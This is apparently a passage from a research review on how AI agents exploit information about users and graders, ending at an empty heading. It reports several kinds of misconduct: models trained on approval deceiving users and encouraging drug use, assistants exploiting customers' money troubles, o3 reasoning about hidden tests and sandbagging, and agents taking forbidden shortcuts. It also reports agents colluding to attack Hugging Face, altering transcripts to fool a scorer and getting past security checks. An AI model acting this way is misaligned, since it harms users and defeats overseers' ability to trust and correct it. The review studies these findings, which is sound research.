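Diplomacy is closer to a negotiation. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need one another's support to make progress, and in the full game they talk privately between turns.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents by self-play on two versions of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In the two-player, zero-sum version, self-play produced an agent better than human experts. In the seven-player version, the self-play agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents first trained on human games. The paper concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play in that version. The rules of movement are essentially the same in both versions, so the contrast suggests that knowledge of human conventions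 becomes valuable when there are more players and the agent needs their cooperation.

In 2022, Bakhtin and co-authors added that knowledge in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent maximises

(expected score) − λ · (distance from human-like play)

The second term measures how far the agent's choice of moves departs from that of a model of human players. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to human conventions but gives it less freedom to search for better moves. Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

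The same year, Meta's Diplomacy team presented Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including negotiation, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It combined a general model of human play with predictions about each player based on their conversations. The results do not show how much each part contributed.

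Language models have since made game-specific human data less necessary, at least for competent play. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. These models presumably learned a good deal about alliances and betrayal from their training text. They mostly played against other models, so the results don't measure how well they would do against people.

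### Persuasion with and without personal data

Persuasion experiments are the closest to the permit example because the agent has to choose what to say to a particular person. They can also isolate the value of personal information by comparing the same model's results with and without it.

Salvi and co-authors (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4. Some debaters received personal data about their opponent, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Setting aside ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to an 81.2% increase in the odds that the opponent would agree more after the debate. Without the data, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

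A larger experiment found no such benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked GPT-4 to write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people. Only some of the messages used the reader's own demographic and political data. These tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that tailoring is unlikely to have added more than about 1 point. Changing the type or number of personal facts did not alter the overall pattern.

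Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27%. Personalisation had only a small effect, less than either of these. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, explain that those experiments personalised models by supplying a person's demographic data or initial opinion through instructions, further training or a personalised reward model.

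The disagreement with Salvi's result may have several causes. Salvi's main figure compares GPT-4 using personal data with human debaters, so it combines the model's own skill with the value of the data, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared GPT-4 with itself. Study size also matters, because Salvi divided 900 people among 12 conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds ran from 26% to 161%, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimated 81%.

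The format may also have contributed, since a model can adjust to its partner during a debate but not in a single message. But the 2025 experiments also used conversations and still found a small effect, so the format is probably not the main explanation. A more important complication is that people reveal their views as they talk, and even a model without personal data can respond to what they say. These experiments therefore measure how much a profile supplied in advance adds to what the model learns during the conversation. The total value of knowing the person could be considerably larger.

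The kind of information may also make a difference. Age and party are weak guides to which argument will persuade someone, like the signal about the permit official that was right only 55% of the time. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and co-authors (2024) instead matched messages to psychological profiles such as personality traits. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the matched messages influenced people significantly more than generic ones, including in how much they were willing to pay. The messages were mainly marketing, health and political appeals, so the larger effect could be due to either the better information or the different subject matter.

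### Persuading with more facts instead of better-chosen ones

Several of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They did not estimate the effect of personalisation, but their results suggest why it may be small. AI moved opinion about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did clearly better than the AI, although 56 of them were elite competitive debaters.

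The number of factual claims explained much of the difference. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

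Paying more attention to the individual did not seem to help the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the persuaders chose and reported their own approaches.

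Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, among several possible reasons why more claims persuade, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. If this is right, presenting more arguments can make up for not knowing the person. Suppose an agent has ten arguments, exactly one of which would persuade a given listener, and doesn't know which. Learning the right argument raises its chance of success from 10% to 100% if it can present only one, but only from 90% to 100% if it can present nine.

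Their data cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If this explanation is right, personal data should help more when messages have to be short. Hackenburg and Margetts's study of single messages found no benefit from personal data, although even one message can contain several arguments.

A fixed strategy also worked well for raising money. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI system to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to use the same strategy with everyone, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but it could still adapt its wording to each person. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.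 About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday decisions. An AI assistant argued against expert recommendations on subjects that people often knew little about, and people seemed more likely to follow the assistant than the expert even without personalisation. Fitting the advice to the person's context and adding warmth did not increase persuasion through greater trust in the assistant. The features that did change persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant.

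### What personal data may do over time

Most persuasion studies last a single session, so they could miss benefits that build up slowly. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information.

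How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. A model without personal data could therefore gain much of the same regard by talking to someone every day. The study was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Personalisation did affect how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice, and the effects differed between the memory and survey versions. A single-session experiment would not measure whether using a fact about a person changes what that person tells the agent later. This could matter to an agent with a long-running goal, because such a change could make the fact worth more or less than its immediate effect on persuasion.

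An agent's goal can also have a much larger effect than the personal data it starts with. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Sabour and co-authors gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective and asked them to reason about what users believed, wanted and feared. The odds that people would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because the advisers had both the hidden objective and the instruction to reason about users, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Still, it shows that a small benefit from profiles doesn't mean an AI adviser has little influence.

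### Why a small benefit supports the argument about general knowledge

In the permit example, knowing about the official added less when the general pitch was better. The same may be true of a model that has learned from a vast amount of text which arguments usually work. The results on persuasion and on the later Overcooked agents fit this account well.

Other explanations fit the same results. Different people may respond to the same arguments, in which case personal data would be of little use even to a weak persuader. Or the models may be unable to use the data effectively. The attempts in 2025 to train models for personalisation count somewhat against this second explanation, but better methods might still be found. A direct test would measure the benefit of the same personal data for models of increasing general ability. If general knowledge is replacing personal data, the benefit should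 shrink as untailored arguments improve. Comparing existing studies cannot settle this, because they also differ in their subjects, formats and kinds of data.

The results are also averages over thousands of strangers, most of whom discussed public questions. An agent that needs a particular permit from one official cannot make up for a refusal by persuading someone else. The outcome can depend on things like which documents the official requires or whether the official is on leave next week, even if knowing the official's age and party does not make the agent more persuasive.

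## Language models in training and testing: what they learn about users and graders

The persuasion experiments gave language models facts about people. Training can also teach a model to pick up on such facts itself, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the model's score, including behaviour that depends on who is giving the score.

Researchers need to distinguish between using information about a person, reasoning about it and seeking it. A model uses a fact about a person if it would behave differently if the fact were different. It reasons about the fact if it discusses it in its chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. It seeks the fact if it acts to find it out, for example by asking a question or opening a file. An assistant that pushes harder when a customer sounds anxious is using the customer's anxiety, even if it never mentions the anxiety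 and did nothing to discover it.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated their satisfaction. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until satisfaction stopped rising.

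In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and gave high ratings for encouragement. In another, users asked for a booking, but the tool returned an error only the model could see. The model's replies were mostly harmless at first, because its developers had trained it for safety. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In two other settings, it learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and to agree with even extreme political opinions.

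None of the users could see the booking tool, so all of them could be deceived by the same lie. People in therapy differ more, and many would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. The model received background information about each user that hinted at which kind they were, for instance by suggesting that they were gullible or made their own decisions.

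Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It responded differently to two users when only the hint about their character differed. The result also held when the background no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied user as 0, the cue was worth only 0.02 per conversation. A model that cannot tell the users apart does best by giving everyone good advice, which satisfies 98% of them, while a model that can tell them apart satisfies 100%. The model still learned to use the cue in training. The harm to the 2% is not counted, because the objective includes only approval.

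The therapy model used information about users but could not seek it, because each conversation was one message and one reply. The booking setting allowed a second exchange, and there the model sometimes asked the user for more details after the tool had failed. Asking mainly let it continue without mentioning the error, so a model that asks a user a question is not always trying to learn something.

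Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies, which worked only in part. The first was to mix examples from two safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered that behaviour.

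The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. Four versions of this filter often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter was in effect a second overseer. The model never had a chance to study it, but still learned replies that satisfied both the filter and the users, because training sampled many replies and reinforced the ones that did.

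Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training. But all the users were simulated, so the experiments do not show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually know nothing about the individual annotators companies pay to rate answers, so a model can learn what works on annotators in general but cannot target a particular one.

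### Using what customers disclose

A company can give an assistant a goal without further training by putting the goal in the system prompt, which contains instructions that customers do not see. Jiang and colleagues tested whether 15 models with such a goal would exploit a customer's difficulties.

The researchers first asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend in an everyday decision. If the model clearly preferred one, they made promoting the other the company's goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

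Each customer's message either said that the customer was distressed, had money trouble, knew little about the subject or had nobody to ask, or said the opposite. Two language models then judged whether each of 619,600 replies pushed the company's option, and whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed by using it as a reason or as pressure to accept. On a sample where two human annotators agreed, the models' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time.

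The main measure compares how much the goal increases exploitation for the two kinds of customer:

targeting effect = (increase for vulnerable customers) − (increase for matched customers who state the opposite)

For example, if a goal raised the exploitation rate from 2% to 20% for anxious customers and from 2% to 13% for calm ones, the targeting effect would be 18 − 11 = 7 percentage points.

Across the nine open models, replies favoured the company's option 13.9% of the time without a goal and 54.1% with one. The targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for money trouble. It rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions offered the assistant points for success and told it to reason about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Because the instructions added both elements at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from reasoning about the customer.

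Having nobody to ask made no clear difference. The effect of having little knowledge was −3.4 points, so the models were more likely to turn a customer's claim to be knowledgeable into a reason to accept.

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's goal and 12 targeted customers' distress or money trouble. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but exploited money trouble less than financial security. In one case, it used a customer's disclosure that they were short of money to help them, advising them not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

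An outside auditor sees only the conversation, so Jiang and colleagues also trained small language models to detect exploitation in it. These detectors distinguished exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, or 83% if they could also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The trained detectors missed more exploitative replies when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic replies, like exploitative ones, mention the customer's difficulty.

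It was much harder to tell whether a company had set the goal, since models sometimes push an option without being given one. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, a detector comparing replies from unfamiliar models ranked a goal-driven push above a spontaneous one only 53% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the detector's training raised this to 84%.

As in the therapy setting, the assistants had no opportunity to seek information, because every customer volunteered the difficulty in a single message and the assistant replied once. Longer conversations could show whether a sales goal makes an assistant more likely to ask customers about their finances.

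### Reasoning about graders during training

Unlike a user, a grader usually scores a model's work without communicating with it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how models think about such graders. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Their main evidence comes from checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before its safety training.

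They ran these checkpoints on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over training, even though this stage of training included no alignment tests. The model never expressed this suspicion in tests of its capabilities, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

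In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about oversight, but it got no better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it directly.

Some of this reasoning was about whether anyone would notice misconduct. In a coding task with no honest solution, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about whether a hidden evaluation would compare the copy with the original. Although the model came to reason more about oversight, its rate of misaligned actions in the survey test ended close to where it had started.

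Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model also searched its environment for a grader that it only assumed was there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both early and late o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its files. They did this in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal an interest in graders.

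This is direct evidence that models seek information, which the studies of users lack, but it does not show why they seek it. An agent might open a grading script to learn what the task requires or what shortcuts the grader would miss, and the report-writing agent could study its reviewer for either reason. Models may also seek grading information at a very different rate in ordinary work, because some of these tests left it where the model could find it.

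Safety training reduced metagaming in some tests but not in others:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions before safety training | Misaligned actions in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with no honest solution | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

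Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large drop in the last test meant that the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or that it had stopped writing down its metagaming.

Metagaming was rare in everyday use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The model showed no awareness of where it was running in any of these cases. The figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down and an automatic monitor flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

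### Reversing the incentive

In one of the o3 tests, the model answers a set of questions after learning that it is being evaluated and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. Nobody gives it a goal, but it may have a motive to underperform. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a reversed version, in which a score below the same threshold would block deployment. They measured the model's reasoning about evaluation using many definitions. This reasoning increased significantly over training in the original version but not in the reversed one.

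This result bears on whether a model's attention follows the value of information. Suppose that deployment is worth 10 to a model, that being caught underperforming is worth −30, and that it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is checking. In the original version, underperforming on purpose has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so the model does better by answering honestly, which loses it the deployment and gives it 0. If it could find out whether anyone was checking, it would underperform only when nobody was, for an average of 5, so the information is worth 5. In the reversed version, the model should do its best whether or not anyone is checking, so knowing this is worth nothing.

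Reasoning increased only in the version where information about oversight could change what the model should do. In both versions, the model was told that it was in an evaluation, so the difference can't be due to only one of them revealing it.

Other explanations are possible. A rule that penalises high scores is strange and resembles known tests for sandbagging, and training may have made the model more likely to remark on suspicious scenarios, whether or not doing so was useful to it. The model's goal is also uncertain. It may have been to get deployed, or to work out which answers would earn a good grade, which is less obvious when high scores have a bad consequence. Either goal would make facts about oversight more valuable in the original version.

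A clearer test would keep the strange rule but tell the model that examiners are certain to detect underperformance. If the model reasons about oversight because the information is valuable, it should then reason less about whether anyone is checking, because it already knows. If it does so because the rule is strange, the reasoning should continue. The existing result also comes from a single scenario and concerns what the model wrote, so it does not show that the model would look for information more often when that information is valuable.

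### Why written reasoning is a poor guide to motives

Chains of thought can misrepresent why a model acts. Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Taken literally, this reasoning would mean the model was trying to help. Williams and colleagues call it motivated reasoning and suggest that the model may have absorbed the justifications it had learned to give users. They draw no firm conclusions about its intentions, because earlier research had found that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

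The o3 reasoning is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and over training it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. Even with the full text of the reasoning, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not directly identify why the model took misaligned actions.

A model may also act on a belief about its grader without writing about it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of runs but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of runs they took such an action without writing about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model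 had not mentioned it.

Telling a model what its grader wants and watching how it responds does not solve the problem, since the model may recognise the test. In one such case, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's, which looked like loyalty to the user, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by using training to change what a model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is behaviour that changes with that belief. They train the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that describe what different parties prefer. The documents never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

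Each measurement compares two copies of a model. One copy learns that graders prefer a certain style of code and users prefer the alternative, while the other learns the reverse. The researchers then count how often each copy writes in the first style:

grader gap = (rate when graders prefer the style and users do not) − (rate when users prefer it and graders do not)

If the first copy used the style 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only that graders like the style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

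The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from the same o3 training run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. The gaps between those three changed much less. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

Another experiment tested whether the model's honesty depended on the grader. To get the access it needs for a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a particular tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

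| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate was close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. But when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise most of the time. One reading is that the model already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

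Facts about the grader could clearly change what the late checkpoint did. However, the researchers put the beliefs into the model themselves, so the experiment measures how strongly the model uses such facts but not how much effort it would make to learn them.

To validate the method, they applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, a behaviour called reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains how reward hacking differs from reward-seeking. A model can learn a fixed trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader, but one that cheats in varied and sophisticated ways is more likely to be tracking what the grader rewards.

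On short coding tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly.

The researchers also trained one model to favour the grader, one to favour the user and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-favouring model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, and note that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

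The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, before its safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

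### Shortcuts in realistic office tasks

Tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, have weaknesses besides their reliance on written reasoning. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, note that a model in a dramatic fictional scenario may just be playing a part. Unclear instructions can also lead to behavior that looks like defiance. Some studies found that models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in a follow-up, attributed much of this to ambiguity about what the model was supposed to do.

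Their benchmark uses seven ordinary office tasks and scores the agent on what it does to the files and services, regardless of what it writes about its motives. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's budget is running out, and the agent has to keep the team's cloud services from slowing down as a result. It can scale the services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval.

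Ten models attempted each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The conditions changed one factor at a time:

| What changed | Change in the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer worked | +15.7 |
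| The rules allowed the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules were vague | +4.8 |
| Someone was watching | about +1 |
| Success became critical | 0.0 |
| The shortcut was allowed but no longer useful, compared with allowed and useful | −7.6 |

The usefulness contrast is the most informative about motives because the rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions. The models mostly stopped taking the shortcut once it no longer helped with the task, which suggests that they had been taking it to get the task done. When the official route no longer worked, the shortcut was the only way to finish, and its use rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the size of this effect depends on how they blocked the route in each task.

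Subtracting the published results for the other conditions from the total leaves 6 shortcuts in 210 monitored runs, compared with 4 in 210 unmonitored ones. One of the 6 seems to be a scoring error, since the agent had followed the official procedure and only moved a file. Monitoring had no visible effect, but the rate without it was already below 2%, which left little room for a reduction. The benchmark did not monitor agents whose official route was blocked, which would be a better test because far more of those agents take the shortcut.

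The models rarely wrote about being in a test. A search of all 1,680 runs found 11 clear cases, and in 10 of them the model did not take the shortcut. In one of those 10, Gemini Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." That run counts as good behaviour in the results, although the model's stated reason was a belief about its examiners.

The benchmark scores shortcuts but not information-gathering, though the agents did gather information as they worked. A review of the agents' actions confirmed that in 83 of the 86 shortcut runs, the agent had taken a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 69 of those 83, it had first opened the rules or another document that set out the limits. Opening the rules is part of doing the job properly, so it is weak evidence of any interest in overseers. To measure that interest, similar tasks could include records of who reviews the work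 and when. Researchers could then count how often agents open those records when a shortcut is useful and when it is not.

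## Recorded incidents: agents that investigated people or their graders

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents looked for information about a person or a grader that nobody had asked for, while people were using or testing them for something else. The incidents are therefore better evidence than staged tests of what agents do when nobody is measuring their interest in overseers, but they are harder to interpret.

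### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

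*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, but many had no honest way to do so. By one estimate, the specified vulnerability can't be used to break into 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs. OpenAI had given agents these impossible tasks by accident.

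Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done. They expected it to fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. So they needed to know how the scorer worked, and hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show them.

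Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. They had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining, all from the hour when most agents joined:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs, from private datasets | 89 |
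| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, but the main one seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

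Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. They may have been curious, but they may also have been looking for anything useful to their task, as in the search for a decisive memo about the permit official.

### What the agents gave up for information

An agent in this evaluation stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not use anything it learned about how that answer was scored. Some agents still arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended. This did not improve their own scores, and a mistake could have made them fail. Other agents ran experiments on the programs they were supposed to break into, knowing that a failed experiment would almost certainly make them fail their own task.

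By Howard's formula, information that arrives after an agent's last decision is worth nothing to that agent, but it can be worth a lot to a group. Suppose a volunteer gives up a 5% chance of passing to discover something that raises the chances of 200 other agents by 1 percentage point each. The others gain 2 expected passes in total and the volunteer loses 0.05, so an agent that cared only about its own score would refuse to volunteer.

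The volunteers therefore seem to have cared about the other agents' success, or at least been inclined to do what other agents asked. Their written reasoning often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective". One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

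Many volunteers also thought they had little to lose. Some had nearly used up their budgets. Others had already seen their calculated flag, which they believed would disqualify them once the scorer found it in their transcripts. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers in this position and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer with a very large budget left worried that it was making a poor trade, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

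Another agent, the first to suggest sending back information about the scorer, prepared an ambitious experiment for its own submission. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting because it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the submission in more than 20%. Few agents in these incidents came closer to explicitly calculating the value of information.

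### How the findings changed their behaviour

The agents often acted on what they learned. After one experiment seemed to have permanently ended a volunteer's run, other agents warned against repeating it, and the group became more cautious. When an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One experiment revealed the start of the command that launched the scorer, and later agents used this to plan more precise experiments.

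Negative findings mattered too. An agent that coordinated much of the group's work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into. It sent other agents to check, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

But the agents never learned the most useful fact about their grader: it did not read transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Because the agents wrongly believed their transcripts would be checked, they spent days on a problem they did not have, an extreme case of metagaming.

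An agent can put great effort into studying its overseer and still neglect the most important question, because a confident mistake can make the answer seem to be worth little. Suppose passing is worth 100, and an agent that has calculated its flag is 95% sure that the scorer reads transcripts. If it submits at once, it expects to pass only if the scorer doesn't read them, so the expected value is 5. If it first tries to make its success look legitimate, it has a 40% chance of managing this in time, so the expected value is 40. If it could find out whether the scorer reads transcripts before choosing, the expected value would be 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43. Finding out therefore seems to be worth only 3. But the scorer doesn't in fact read transcripts, and learning this would raise the agent's expected value from 40 to 100.

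The impossible tasks probably contributed to the attack, much as blocking the official route made shortcuts more common in the office tasks. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat, and this search led many agents to the board. However, they did not compare these agents with a similar group given only solvable tasks.

### Whom the agents were trying to deceive

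At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in making small test alterations. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. In their searches, they found only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

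The value of information would predict this pattern. The agents believed that the scorer alone decided whether they passed, so they had no reason to expect facts about human readers to improve their scores. If they had believed a person would grade them, they might have studied that person instead.

One episode suggests that some agents treated people differently from computers. An agent realised that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others whether it should. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

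### Limits of the investigation

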